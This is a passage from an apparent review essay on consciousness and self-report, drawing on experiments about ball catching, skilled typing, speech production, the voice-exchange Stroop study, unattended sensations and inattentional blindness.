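The factor (T − t) cancels, so the tangent grows steadily for the whole flight. The angle also keeps rising, though more and more slowly, even while the ball is falling. If the ball is going to land in front of the person, the angle rises and then drops. If it is going overhead, the angle rises faster and faster. A person can catch the ball by running at whatever speed keeps the angle rising at a decreasing rate, without working out where the ball will land. Films of people running to catch balls fit this strategy closely.

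Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked whether people know that they use gaze angle to catch a ball. All 18 people in their first experiment thought they were better than average at ball games. Only one, a physics student trying to work out the answer on the spot, mentioned gaze angle, and that student got its use wrong. The rest credited "experience" or said they watched for the top of the ball's flight, which someone directly in its path cannot see.

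In the second experiment, the researchers explained gaze angle to 24 students and asked how it would change for balls on five different paths. Accuracy was as high as 98% for some paths but only 28% for a ball caught at eye level, where most students thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were about as confident in that answer as in the others, and those who played for the university or region were no more accurate than the rest. Reed and colleagues think that people imagine the throw from the side, see the ball go up and down, and conclude that their eyes must do the same. This reasoning happens to give the right answer for most of the other paths.

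In the third experiment, nine people caught balls while concentrating on their gaze, and after each throw they chose from seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. For the throw that each person caught closest to eye level, only one of the nine chose the correct description. Six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said it had dropped sharply at the last moment.

The six were not far wrong, since the rise does slow down towards the end. Reed and colleagues reply that people in earlier work controlled their running using changes at steeper angles than these, so they must be able to detect such changes. But that shows only that the system guiding the legs can detect them. The two who reported a drop are more striking, but the larger group who imagined the catch provide stronger evidence of confident error.

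Catchers may use some other quantity that correlates with gaze angle. Reed and colleagues answer that any such quantity would be so closely tied to the angle that a person conscious of it could easily work out the right answer. This assumes that people can freely combine whatever they are conscious of, which follows from theories that equate consciousness with wide access. Someone who thinks people can experience more than they can access could say that the catchers saw their gaze rise and then described it badly.

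### Whether experts should think about what they are doing

Anyone who ran so that their gaze went up and then down would miss the ball. Reed and colleagues therefore suggest that the catching mechanism works better if people's theories about it cannot affect it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held a broader version of this view, arguing that experts at their best are absorbed in what they are doing and respond to the situation without reflecting on it. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described an informal test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers read out about once a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

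Research on choking, which means doing worse than usual because the occasion matters, seems to support Dreyfus. A common explanation is that pressure leads people to attend to steps they normally perform automatically. In *When paying attention becomes counterproductive* (2002), Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and colleagues tested the effect of such attention. Experienced golfers putted less accurately when they attended to their swing than when they listened for a tone. Experienced footballers dribbled worse with their stronger foot when they had to track which side of the foot touched the ball than when they listened for a word. Novices showed the opposite pattern, and so did the experienced players when they used their weaker foot.

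The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former ballet dancer, disputes what these experiments show. Footballers do not normally track which side of the foot touches the ball, so the instruction may disrupt them because it is odd, not because attention itself is harmful. Montero adds that experts keep improving, which is hard to explain if they never attend to how they perform. The typing study partly answers the objection about oddness. Sorting letters by colour is also unusual while typing, but it did not disrupt typists, whereas sorting letters by which hand types them did. Montero could still hold that attention to other aspects of a skill helps, even if attention to the hands disrupts typing.

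Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) argue in *Cognition in Skilled Action* that almost all skilled action involves "meshed" control. Thought deals with strategy, such as how fast to take a bend, while automatic processes carry out the movements, and thought does more as the task gets harder. An easy putt in a laboratory requires little strategy, which can explain why doing a second task at the same time often does little harm to expert performance. Their account also predicts that experts will remember less about routine performances than about difficult ones.

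Christensen and Bicknell, in *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, followed a mountain biker who had to cope with major changes of technique and equipment. They found adjustments too large for automatic mechanisms to make, yet too quick and complex for thought as the classical theories of skill describe it. The study shows that people can solve problems in the middle of a movement, but because the rider was a learner, it provides less evidence about whether experts do so when everything is going well.

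Shepherd (2015), in *Conscious Control over Action*, similarly distinguishes the executive side of an action (planning, monitoring and revising it) from the implementational side (carrying the plan out). A swordsman's decision to bait an opponent into leaving one side open is executive, while his lunges and changes of grip are implementational. Brain damage can impair one side and largely spare the other. Some patients have trouble performing basic movements, while others move well enough but no longer understand what a tool is for.

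The two sides also affect each other. In one experiment that Shepherd describes, people's brains responded less strongly to a sound when they had produced it by choosing to press a button, but not when magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex made their finger press it. Shepherd takes this to show that intentions shape even low-level processing of sensory feedback, and says that the line between the executive and the implementational is not sharp. However, that is a claim about control. An intention could affect how a sound is processed without the person being conscious of the intention at that moment, so the experiment does not show that consciousness caused the weaker response.

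The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Dreyfus denied that experts deliberate when things are going well, and the choking studies show that attending to well-practised details can harm performance. Montero, Shepherd, and Christensen and colleagues mostly defend attention to goals, difficulties and the details an expert has a reason to change. Few of them would advise a typist to think about the left ring finger. Dreyfus and Montero still disagree about whether a fully absorbed expert is thinking, and experiments that measure only performance can't settle that.

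### Neither automatic nor controlled

Psychologists have often sorted behaviour into automatic processes, which are fast, effortless and hard to change, and controlled ones, which are slow, effortful and flexible. Skilled typing has features of both. It is fast and takes little effort, and the finger movements are as practised as any habit, yet typists can produce new sentences, change their minds halfway through a word, and stop when they spot an error.

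The two-loop account deals with this by splitting the task between a flexible outer loop and an automatic inner loop. The split is a good approximation, but some evidence doesn't fit it neatly. Typists sometimes make corrections they cannot report, although correction is supposed to be the outer loop's job. The hand cue shows that a deliberate instruction can change how the inner loop runs. Typists also differ in how they divide the work. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* found that people's reports of where their attention went varied with the task, their proficiency and whether they typed with ten fingers or in a style of their own. These are self-reports, however, and typists' reports about their own typing are not reliable.

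Since the features of automaticity need not occur together, Pinet and Nozari place tasks on a spectrum, with typing more automatic than composing a letter and less automatic than blinking at a puff of air. But being partly automatic doesn't make typing partly conscious. People in the Stroop task can't help reading the word, yet they are fully conscious of it.

Of the five ways of denying a sharp divide, the evidence from typing and catching best supports the claim that the criteria for consciousness can conflict. When the computer corrects an error, the typist's fingers slow down, but the typist reports having typed the word correctly. People press backspace to reach their goal and then deny having corrected anything. Catchers confidently misdescribe their own gaze. The evidence also partly supports the claim that people are conscious only of results, because typists know which word they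 have typed but little about how their fingers typed it. But a letter appearing and then vanishing is also a result, and some typists could not report removing one. Typists can also detect errors without seeing any text, which suggests some awareness of the typing itself.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that people settle what they were conscious of only when someone asks. Some typists denied making an error and then, when asked the next question, said they had tried to correct one. Perhaps the question prompted a new judgement, or perhaps it reminded them of something they had been aware of all along. These experiments do not show that consciousness is graded or indeterminate, because the researchers mostly asked yes-or-no questions about errors and did not ask how clearly people had experienced them.

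Someone who believes in a sharp divide can therefore accept almost all of these findings. There may be two separate monitoring systems, one conscious and one not, and this view predicts that they will sometimes disagree. But the line between the loops doesn't match the line between what typists can and cannot report. Their reports include some of what the fingers do and leave out much of the outer loop's work. Choosing words is the outer loop's main job, yet typists can no more say how a word came to mind than speakers can.

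## Producing a spoken sentence

In most typing experiments, someone else chooses the words. A speaker also has to decide what to say and find the words, so speech is a better test of how much people know about how they plan their own actions.

Suppose a woman hears a crash, looks into the living room and calls to her partner, "The dog broke the vase." According to the standard account of speech production, developed by the psychologist Willem Levelt, she forms a message, chooses words, fits them into a grammatical frame, works out how they sound and moves her mouth, checking the result as she goes.

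### From the message to the voice

The message represents what she wants to get across, but does not yet contain words. She could report it fairly well. If her partner had interrupted as she drew breath, she could have told him that she was about to say something about the dog. She would find it harder to explain why she mentioned the dog and not the mess on the floor. Levelt's model doesn't explain that choice either. *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) points out that Levelt assigned the message to a component called the conceptualizer and set aside the question of where intentions come from.

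She then chooses words, such as "dog" over "puppy" or the animal's name. Psychologists of language call the entry she selects a lemma, which holds a word's meaning and grammatical properties but not its sound. People rarely notice making this choice. When it is slow, they may weigh "broke" against "smashed" and can say afterwards that they did, but not how the two words came to mind.

The grammatical frame makes the dog the subject and puts the verb in the past tense. She could have said, "The vase got broken by the dog," and most speakers could not say why they used one form rather than the other. Velmans cites the psychologist Kathryn Bock's view that skilled speakers plan grammar fairly automatically, while deciding what to say and putting it into words takes effort.

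To work out the sound form, she retrieves the sounds of each word and divides them into syllables. A syllable can include sounds from two words. If she had said "broke it", the "k" would probably have moved to the start of the second syllable, as in "bro-kit", without her deciding to move it. She could report the sounds once she had heard them aloud or in her head, but not how she had arranged them into syllables.

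In articulation, she turns this plan into movements of the lips, tongue, jaw and vocal cords. The psychologist Julian Jaynes, in *The Consciousness of Consciousness*, held that people consciously decide what to say, how and when, and that the sequence of sounds is then "somehow done for us". He added that anyone who tries to speak with full consciousness of their articulation will stop speaking. This is too strong, since people practising a foreign accent attend to the position of their tongue and keep talking, though they may talk slowly.

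Finally, she monitors what she says. In Levelt's model, she can check the plan before she speaks and listen to her own voice. She can report an error she notices, but she makes other adjustments without noticing. When an experimenter shifts the pitch of a speaker's voice in their headphones, the speaker's own pitch moves the other way. *Auditory Cortex Processes Variation in Our Own Speech* describes this kind of adjustment as unconscious, and *Motor constellation theory* reports that it happens within 150 milliseconds. The people who steered their hands to straighten a tilted line made similar corrections without noticing.

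### How long the stages take

Most estimates of the timing come from experiments in which people name pictures, because the researcher knows exactly when the task begins. Indefrey and Levelt (2004) combined the results of 82 experiments in *The spatial and temporal signatures of word production components* to estimate when each stage happens, and Indefrey revised the estimates in 2011. Carota, Schoffelen and colleagues (2022) ran a more recent test in *The Time Course of Language Production as Revealed by Pattern Classification*. They recorded the magnetic fields of 34 people's brains as the people named 134 pictures of animals, foods, tools and clothes, and trained a computer program to identify from the recordings what kind of word a person was preparing. The table gives all three sets of figures, in milliseconds after the picture appears.

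| Stage | 2004 estimate | Revised estimate | Recordings from 34 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 100–200 | 0–200, including seeing the picture | 150–250 (kind of object) |
| Choice of word | 175–250 | 200 to about 275 | Not tested separately |
| Sound form | 217–530 | 275–450 | 250–350 (length of the word), 350–450 (number of similar-sounding words) |

The estimates assume that a person starts to speak about 600 milliseconds after seeing the picture. According to *ERP topographic analyses from concept to articulation in word production studies*, even young adults often take longer, and some groups take well over a second. Nobody knows whether the extra time is spread equally across the stages or falls mostly in one.

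Naming a picture takes only one word, so these figures leave out the grammatical frame. *Tracking the time course of multi-word noun phrase production with ERPs* compared naming an object with a bare noun and naming it with a short phrase. A pattern of brain activity that began about 190 milliseconds after the picture appeared lasted 14 milliseconds longer when people added a word such as "the", and 11 milliseconds longer when they added an adjective as well. The researchers linked the difference to grammar. *Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental* argues that speakers choose words as they go rather than preparing the whole sentence first, so our speaker may still have been looking for "vase" while she was saying "dog".

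Some researchers doubt that the stages happen in order. *Riding the Lexical Speedway*, a review, concludes that the data behind the 2004 figures are not enough to show reliably when a word is chosen. Earlier magnetic recordings, discussed by Carota and colleagues, showed responses to a word's meaning and to its form at almost the same time, 130 to 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The model in *Language Production and Prediction in a Parallel Activation Model* is meant to explain both sets of findings. In this model, the brain first activates the whole word, meaning and sound together, and then processes its parts in whatever order the task requires. The newer recordings favour the ordered account, but longer words usually have fewer words that sound like them, so it is hard to be sure which property produced the two later effects.

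These figures show when brain activity carries information about an object or a word, not when the speaker becomes aware of it. A person cannot stop a quarter of a second into naming a picture to report what they are conscious of. The better evidence about awareness comes from times when speaking goes slowly or goes wrong.

### Missing words and early corrections

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), asked what a person has in mind when they intend to say something but have not yet said it. He thought the intention was a definite state of consciousness, although it contained hardly any words or images. As words come to mind, the speaker accepts those that fit the intention and rejects those that don't.

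This is easiest to see in the tip-of-the-tongue state, when a person is sure they know a word but cannot produce it. In the classic study, published in 1966, Roger Brown and David McNeill read definitions of rare words to 56 students and questioned those who felt on the verge of finding the word. These students could name the first letter more than half the time and often knew roughly how long the word was. They also recognised that other words that came to mind were wrong.

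Someone in a tip-of-the-tongue state has access to the meaning of a word and to part of its form. They may be fully conscious of the first letter and fully conscious that the rest is missing, so their partial access does not imply a lower degree of consciousness. They are also aware of looking for the word and of getting close, which shows that a person can be aware of more than the finished product. However, they cannot report how the search works.

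Speakers also stop some errors very early. Levelt analysed 959 spontaneous corrections people made while describing coloured patterns. One speaker got as far as the "v" of "vertical", stopped, and said "horizontal". It takes time to hear a sound, recognise that it belongs to the wrong word and halt the mouth, so the speaker had probably detected the error before making any sound. In a 1982 study, Michael Motley, Carl Camden and Bernard Baars tried to induce slips of the tongue, some of which would have produced a rude phrase. People's skin responses, a measure of arousal, were stronger when the slip would have been rude, even on trials where they avoided it.

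The skin response suggests that something in the speaker had registered the rude phrase, but it doesn't show that the speaker was conscious of it. Someone who stops at "v-" presumably knows that they have stopped, but they may not have known what was wrong before they stopped, since some typists deny errors they have corrected.

Grammatical choices are even less noticeable to speakers. In 1982, Levelt and Stephanie Kelter reported telephoning Dutch shopkeepers to ask when they closed. Some callers asked "At what time?" and others "What time?" The shopkeepers tended to match the question, answering "At five o'clock" or "Five o'clock". Bock found in 1986 that the effect does not depend on repeating words. People who had just repeated a passive sentence were more likely to use a passive to describe an unrelated picture. Speakers in both studies did not need to notice the pattern to reuse it,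 though some may have noticed it.

Speakers' reuse of sentence patterns suggests that grammatical planning is partly automatic, but it also draws on limited resources. Robert Hartsuiker and Pashiera Barkhuysen (2006) asked people to complete sentences while keeping a few unrelated words in memory. The extra load led people with a small memory span for speech to make more agreement errors, such as using a plural verb with a singular subject. Speakers can also plan grammar in different ways without any difference in how quickly they start. *Neural signatures of syntactic variation in speech planning* reports that people took equally long to begin two kinds of sentence with different grammar, although their eye movements and brain activity differed during planning.

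### Hearing a word one did not say

In all these cases, the speaker seems to have some standard for judging whether the words are right. In Levelt's model, this standard is the message, which exists before the words do. Some theorists argue that speakers often have only a vague idea of what they mean and find out the details by listening to themselves. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, tested this by making people hear their own voice saying something they had not said.

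The experiment used a Stroop task with 250 colour words in Swedish, and the analysis covered 78 people. They named aloud the colour each word was printed in and heard their own voice through sound-isolating headphones. On four trials, a program blocked the person's voice and played a recording of them saying another word earlier in the session. The program swapped *grå* (grey) and *grön* (green), which sound alike. The recording always matched the printed word, so people heard themselves make the mistake that people tend to make in a Stroop task.

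The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen. It also followed four ordinary trials, in which participants repeated what they had said 99.4% of the time. In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked general questions first, then revealed the trick and asked participants whether they had noticed it.

The researchers analysed 155 exchanges. They left out every exchange that came after a person's first detection, because someone who has noticed one trick will listen for others. When the recording began within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the person's voice, people detected 32% of the exchanges. That figure includes vague hunches, as well as suspicions that people mentioned only after they learned about the trick. When the timing was worse, detection was nearly twice as common.

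People failed to detect 91 exchanges. On 35 of these, they reported having said the inserted word. On another 15 they corrected themselves unprompted, for example by saying "I mean grey". On 27 they answered with the word they had actually said, but told the interviewer that they had been correcting a mistake. The remaining 14 were unclear. Lind and colleagues therefore concluded that people accepted the inserted word as their own in 77 (85%) of the undetected exchanges, which is half of all the exchanges they analysed.

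In a 2015 commentary, Sophie Meekings and colleagues objected that people had detected about 73% of the exchanges, too many for hearing to be the main way speakers know what they mean. The same figure results from taking all 284 successful exchanges and treating all but the 77 clear acceptances as detected, including the 129 exchanges that came after someone had already noticed the trick. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, replied that they wanted to know how people monitor their speech in everyday life, not how well they can do it when on guard. Using only each person's first exchange, which avoids the problem of exclusions, they found a detection rate of 38%, although half of those exchanges were badly timed. This seems the fairest single figure, and it means that most exchanges went undetected.

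Meekings and colleagues also argued that hearing the recording was not like hearing one's own voice, which reaches a speaker partly through the bones of the head. People might have mistaken any voice in their headphones for their own. Lind and colleagues accepted this possibility but denied that it weakened their case. If speakers work out what they have said from the available evidence, a plausible voice from another source should sometimes mislead them.

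The last objection was that the Stroop task uses up the mental resources people need to monitor themselves, so the result may not apply to conversation. Lind and colleagues answered that the task makes monitoring unusually easy, because people are watching for mistakes, have just seen the right answer on the screen, and know that they rarely get it wrong. Both sides could be right, and only an experiment with ordinary conversation would show which effect matters more.

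The responses limit what the experiment shows about meaning. In 42 of the 77 accepted exchanges, people corrected the supposed mistake. They knew which colour they had meant to name, so hearing their voice changed their belief about the word they had said but did not supply the meaning they intended. Lind and colleagues suggest that hearing matters more in settings such as a dinner party, where nothing determines the right remark in advance. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Owens (2014), in *You Don't Know What You're Saying*, also reports that adults who lose their hearing can speak for a long time before their speech deteriorates. Andreas Lind agreed that hearing is not speakers' only source of information about what they are saying.

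### Do speakers plan their sentences consciously?

In the 1950s, the neuropsychologist Karl Lashley claimed that no activity of the mind is ever conscious. His main example was language. Thoughts come to us with subject, verb and object already in place, and we have no experience of putting them there. Lashley had also argued that slips of the tongue and of typing show that people plan words ahead. When someone asks for a "cuff of coffee", the "f" comes from "coffee", so they must have been preparing that word before they said it.

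For grammar and sound form, speech supports Lashley's claim. The support is less clear for word choice, where a person may try "broke", then "smashed", and decide between them. Lashley could say that each word is a product of mental activity that itself remains hidden. But if every step that people notice counts as a product, no observation could count against the claim.

Velmans draws a similar conclusion from pauses in speech, when speakers look for a word and feel only effort. People tend to breathe at the boundaries of clauses and sentences, but they hesitate inside them, where they seem to be working out an idea or choosing words. If planning were conscious, speakers should notice more than effort when they hesitate. They find planning no easier to observe when they say a sentence only in their heads. Velmans concludes that "there is a sense" in which we know what we want to say only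 after we have said it.

That sense must be narrow. As James observed, a speaker who rejects a word because it isn't what they meant already knows something about what they meant. By speaking, they learn only the exact wording and sometimes a consequence of it that they had not foreseen. The argument also relies on people noticing and remembering what went through their minds in a pause of perhaps a second.

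Velmans uses examples like this to argue that consciousness plays no part in the processing that produces speech. The philosopher Block, in *Evidence against epiphenomenalism*, replies that showing consciousness is unnecessary for a task does not show that it plays no part in it. A business degree is not necessary for getting rich, but it helps some people do it. Similarly, experience might contribute when people plan sentences, even if a brain could plan them without it.

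Block adds a positive argument, which compares two arrangements of the mind. Both contain specialised systems, such as those that process grammar, and an executive system that handles reasoning, report and deliberate action. In one arrangement, information from the specialised systems has to pass through experience to reach the executive system. In the other, experience is a side branch with no influence on anything. If the second were right, we might expect some information to reach the executive system without being experienced. Block found no convincing case of this among those Velmans had collected. Ideas that "pop into" people's heads are no exception. The executive system may work on them unconsciously, and people can report them once they become conscious. The first arrangement explains this and the second does not.

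Speech offers an everyday example of Block's first arrangement. After hearing herself say "the vase", our speaker might realise that there are two vases and add "the blue one". What she heard would then have influenced what she said next. Velmans can answer that the information influenced her and the experience only accompanied it. Neither Block nor Velmans has a speaker who processes the same information without the experience, so we can't tell from speech which of them is right.

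Typists who correct errors and sincerely deny it are a problem for Block's first arrangement if correcting a word requires the executive system, but not if the specialised systems can make the correction themselves. Velmans's reply to the objection that language belongs to such systems makes the issue harder to settle. In *Consciousness From a First-Person Perspective* (1991), he argues that speakers must also fit their words to the listener and the situation, which takes general knowledge of the world. The more speech relies on general knowledge, the less plausible it is that specialised systems produce it alone. Block thought the evidence gave little support to any theory. Velmans denies holding that consciousness is a mere side effect.

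Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objects to the conceptualizer itself. He argues that if the message already specifies what the speaker will say, most of the hard work is done before Levelt's model begins, and some inner author must have done it. In Dennett's alternative, as Lind and colleagues describe it, many specialised processes propose words and phrases at the same time and compete to control the voice, within limits set by the speaker's current frame of mind. None of them could compose the sentence alone. The content settles over milliseconds as one proposal wins, and the speaker often learns what it is by speaking.

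There is some evidence that alternatives compete. When people make a slip, the muscles for the intended sound and the mistaken one are often both active. But this is competition between sounds, while Dennett's proposal concerns what the speaker means. Lind and colleagues think the voice-exchange experiment fits Dennett's view, but the participants knew exactly which colour they were supposed to name. Dennett's account also needs the speaker's frame of mind to do much of the selecting, because otherwise a speaker would have no reason to reject a proposal that had won. The account must then explain how that frame of mind comes to favour the dog over the mess on the floor, which is close to the question that Levelt set aside.

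Dennett's model does not by itself rule out a sharp line between conscious and unconscious processing, since the competition among proposals might be entirely unconscious and the winner entirely conscious. Dennett allows that speakers sometimes weigh proposals consciously, but a few conscious steps among many unconscious ones are also compatible with a sharp line.

White uses speech to question verbal report, the method that researchers use to study consciousness. White asks readers to say a sentence aloud and then consider how they did it. Nobody can list the movements they made, let alone explain how they made them. A verbal report is a spoken sentence, so speakers also cannot describe the process that produces the report "I saw it". In an informal survey by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, cognitive psychologists ranked verbal report as the best behavioural evidence that a person has had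 an experience. White thinks this trust rests on a common-sense belief that reporting is a conscious, voluntary act. On White's account, information becomes reportable because it has a route to the system that produces speech, whether or not it is conscious. It is not even clear whether conscious information remains conscious once it is put into words.

The argument removes one reason for trusting reports, but gives no reason to think they are wrong. People can see where the door is even though they cannot describe how their eyes and brain produce sight. White accepts that perhaps only conscious information can reach the speech system, and says nobody knows how to test this.

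In the voice-exchange experiment, people reported saying "green" when a recording proved that they had said "grey". Their headphones had just played "green" in their own voice, so their reports were accurate about what they had heard but wrong about what they had said.

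## Things seen or felt outside attention

People rarely attend to the pressure of their shoes. When someone mentions it, they feel it at once, and it may seem to them that they had felt it all along. People often notice a refrigerator's hum only when it stops, and then feel that they had been hearing it for some time. In both cases, it is unclear whether people experienced the pressure or the hum before they paid attention to it.

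The philosopher John Searle wrote in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that while he concentrated on his work, he was conscious of his tight shoes and a slight headache from the previous night's wine, though he paid no attention to either. The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock concluded in *Inattentional Blindness* (1998) that there is no conscious perception without attention. Schwitzgebel (2006), in *Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?*, calls Searle's position the rich view of experience and Mack and Rock's the thin view.

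People can't check whether they feel their shoes when they aren't paying attention to them, because checking turns their attention to the shoes. Schwitzgebel compares this to a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever the child opens the door.

### Sampling experience at random moments

To avoid the problem, Schwitzgebel gave 21 people beepers to wear during an ordinary day. The beeper sounded at an unpredictable time, between a minute and an hour after they set it, and they wrote down what they had been experiencing just before. They collected about 17 samples each on average and discussed them with Schwitzgebel within a day. Some people reported everything they had experienced. Others reported only on vision, touch, the far right of their visual field or their left foot.

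Eight of the 13 people who answered about vision reported seeing something in every sample. People reported touch less often, in a median of 76.5% of samples. The four people who answered about the far right of their visual field reported seeing something there in a median of 63% of samples. The four who answered about their left foot reported feeling it in 16%, 18%, 80% and 92% of their samples.

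When people said they had no tactile experience at a given moment, Schwitzgebel asked whether an imagined twin with no sense of touch could have had exactly the same experience. Most said yes, so they were denying any tactile experience at all. But everyone reported some experience of things they had not been attending to. If they were right about what they had been attending to, this counts against the thin view, that we experience only what we attend to.

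Prior opinion explains little of the disagreement. Eleven people began by leaning towards the rich view and ten towards the thin one, but their results went against their leaning almost as often as with it. The reports of the person who felt the left foot 92% of the time, and who had begun with a thin view, suggest a better explanation. This person rarely felt the foot separately, and usually reported a general sense of the body's posture and its contact with things, in which the foot was a small part. Someone with the same vague sense who was looking for a distinct feeling in the foot might have answered "no". The four people may therefore have differed less in what they felt than in what they counted as feeling a foot. The *Bodily Awareness* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes awareness of the body as surprisingly weak, given how much information the body constantly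 supplies, which leaves plenty of room for such differences.

Schwitzgebel listed other possible errors. People may have reported what they knew must have been there, such as a wall to their right, instead of what they experienced. The beep may have prompted a feeling that they mistakenly thought came before it. They may also have had a faint sensation and forgotten it in the second before they answered. Schwitzgebel tentatively concluded that experience is at least as rich as the participants reported, but worried that some had confused remembering an object with remembering how it looked. With only four people per question, the study also can't show how often people in general feel their feet.

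By the end, all the participants held the moderate view that people experience some unattended things but not all of them. Schwitzgebel notes that this is the hardest view to explain. Psychological theories include both attention and processing without it, but no accepted mechanism explains why only some unattended sensations would be conscious.

### A sound people notice when it stops

Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023), in *Experiencing without knowing?*, created a laboratory version of the refrigerator's hum. Participants heard a mixture of sounds, such as a cat, a siren and a tone, and on two thirds of the 48 trials the mixture included a quiet, steady hiss. The other sounds stopped one by one while participants answered questions such as "Do you hear cats?" Once only the hiss or silence remained, the experimenters asked whether participants heard anything. They then stopped the hiss,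 asked whether participants had noticed a change, and tested whether they could tell which of two slightly different hisses had been playing.

On 12.3% of the trials with a hiss, people said they heard nothing and then noticed that something had stopped. The main analysis covered the 40 of 103 people who did this at least four times. The published odds correspond to about 71% correct choices on these trials and about 82% when people had heard the hiss all along. When people noticed nothing even at the end, they chose no better than chance.

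Amir and colleagues argue that the hiss was the same in every case, so any unconscious processing of it should also have been the same. If people could identify the hiss only when they noticed it stop, they must have experienced it while it played, without having access to the experience. This would be phenomenal consciousness without access. The researchers also ruled out a simpler explanation, that people identified the hiss from its ending alone. Another 40 people who heard only 30 to 50 milliseconds of hiss identified it less well, even on trials where they said they had heard it.

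But the same sound does not produce the same response in the nervous system each time. People may have noticed the ending only on trials when the signal was stronger. The difference between noticing and not noticing was also barely significant (p = 0.048). The timing of the denials suggests that caution also played a part. Over the first four trials with a hiss, people denied hearing it and then noticed it stop more often than they heard it throughout. After that, the order reversed. Perhaps they were learning that a faint hiss counted as "something".

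In this experiment, unlike the refrigerator example, the participants were listening for sounds and answering a direct question about them, so inattention is a poor explanation of why they missed the hiss. The study is therefore better evidence about access than about attention. The researchers call the effect rare and accept that they cannot fully exclude unconscious processing.

### Attention as selection, and as a matter of degree

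Koch and Tsuchiya (2007), in *Attention and consciousness*, describe attention as a way of coping with too much information. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye, carrying roughly a megabyte of data per second, and the brain selects a small part of it for full processing. Sometimes the stimulus determines the selection, as when something flickers or moves. At other times people deliberately attend to a place, a colour or an object, as when they look for their keys. Koch and Tsuchiya's argument concerns only this deliberate kind, which they call top-down attention.

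Psychologists routinely compare conditions of more and less attention, even though selection sounds all-or-nothing. Lopez (2024), in *Degrees of Attention and Degrees of Consciousness*, discusses two ways to understand how much attention a thing gets: by the share of processing resources it receives or, following the philosopher Sebastian Watzl, by how high it ranks among a person's current priorities. For someone reading on a train, the page might rank first, the announcements lower and their shoes near the bottom. On either measure, "unattended" may often mean "receiving very little attention".

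### Whether consciousness needs attention

Koch and Tsuchiya argue that attention and consciousness are distinct processes and that either can occur without the other. As evidence of attention without consciousness, they cite a study in which pictures of nudes attracted attention to their location even though a technique called continuous flash suppression had made them invisible. For heterosexual viewers, only pictures of the opposite sex did so. In another study, an invisible word influenced how people responded to the next word only if they were attending when the invisible word appeared.

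For consciousness without attention, Koch and Tsuchiya rely on experiments in which people do two tasks at once. One task, at the centre of gaze, is hard enough to occupy attention. In the other, a photograph flashes at the edge of vision, and people have to say whether it contains an animal. People did about as well on both tasks together as on each alone. Yet they could not tell a half-red, half-green disc from its mirror image while doing the central task. Participants were often confident about the photographs and said they saw them, though indistinctly. Koch and Tsuchiya add that people can get the gist of a scene shown for only 30 milliseconds, which leaves little time for top-down attention to help.

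Others argue that consciousness requires attention. They include the psychologist Michael Cohen and colleagues, and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who holds that perceptual representations at an intermediate level of processing become conscious when a person attends to them. Cohen and colleagues can accept the results with invisible nudes, because they claim that attention is necessary for consciousness, not that it is enough. Only the results with photographs challenge their view. Koch and Tsuchiya write of a "near absence" of attention in that case, and grant that trained, concentrating participants may have had some attention left for the edge of the screen.

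If attention comes in degrees, this concession turns the dispute into one about how much attention consciousness needs. Those who think attention is necessary can say that a very small amount was enough for the animal but not for the disc. But no experiment can show that attention to a visible object was exactly zero, so the claim that some attention is always necessary becomes very hard to test.

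### Inattentional blindness

The best-known evidence that consciousness needs attention is inattentional blindness, the failure to report a clearly visible object while attending to something else. In Mack and Rock's version, people judge which arm of a cross is longer when the cross appears for a fifth of a second. After a few trials, an unexpected shape appears alongside the cross, and the experimenter then asks whether they noticed anything unusual. In Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris's (1999) version, people count basketball passes in a film while a woman in a gorilla suit walks through the scene for five seconds.

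*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of viewers miss the gorilla, and that more than 80% missed the shape in some of Mack and Rock's studies. On the usual reading, these people did not see the object at all. Even Koch and Tsuchiya accept that people must attend to something novel or unexpected to become conscious of it. Their evidence concerns the gist of a scene, which people can report even when the photograph is unexpected.

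Schwitzgebel objects that failing to recognise something is different from having no experience of it. A viewer who does not recognise a gorilla may still experience a dark blob among the players. Or they may have seen the gorilla and forgotten it before being asked, an explanation psychologists call inattentional amnesia.

### What people know about objects they did not notice

Nartker and colleagues ran five online experiments with more than 25,000 people to test whether those who say they didn't notice an unexpected object have any information about it. Each person had only one trial with such an object, because after that they would expect another.

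The first experiment followed Mack and Rock's design. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, at the left or right edge of the display. The researchers asked people whether they had noticed anything unusual that wasn't in the earlier trials, then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 had noticed nothing unusual, and 63.6% of those chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

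The later experiments varied the question and the object. In three of them, some people were shown no extra object but still had to say whether they had noticed one. The researchers used these people's false alarms to calculate a criterion for the first time in this kind of study. In the last two experiments, people counted how often moving squares bounced off the sides of a box while an extra shape crossed the screen for five seconds. Because each person gave one answer, the sensitivity and criterion describe the whole group as if it were a single observer.

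| Experiment | People analysed | Unexpected object | Noticed nothing | Sensitivity (d') of those who noticed nothing | Criterion for "Did you notice?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 374 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 28.6% | Side 0.51 | Not measured |
| 2 | 1,261 | Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 27.7% | Colour 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 5,296 | Red line, 0.2 seconds | 30.9% | Side 0.34 (the most confident only) | Not measured |
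| 4 | 1,278 | Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 57.3% | Colour 0.82, shape 0.21, side 0.07 | 0.85 |
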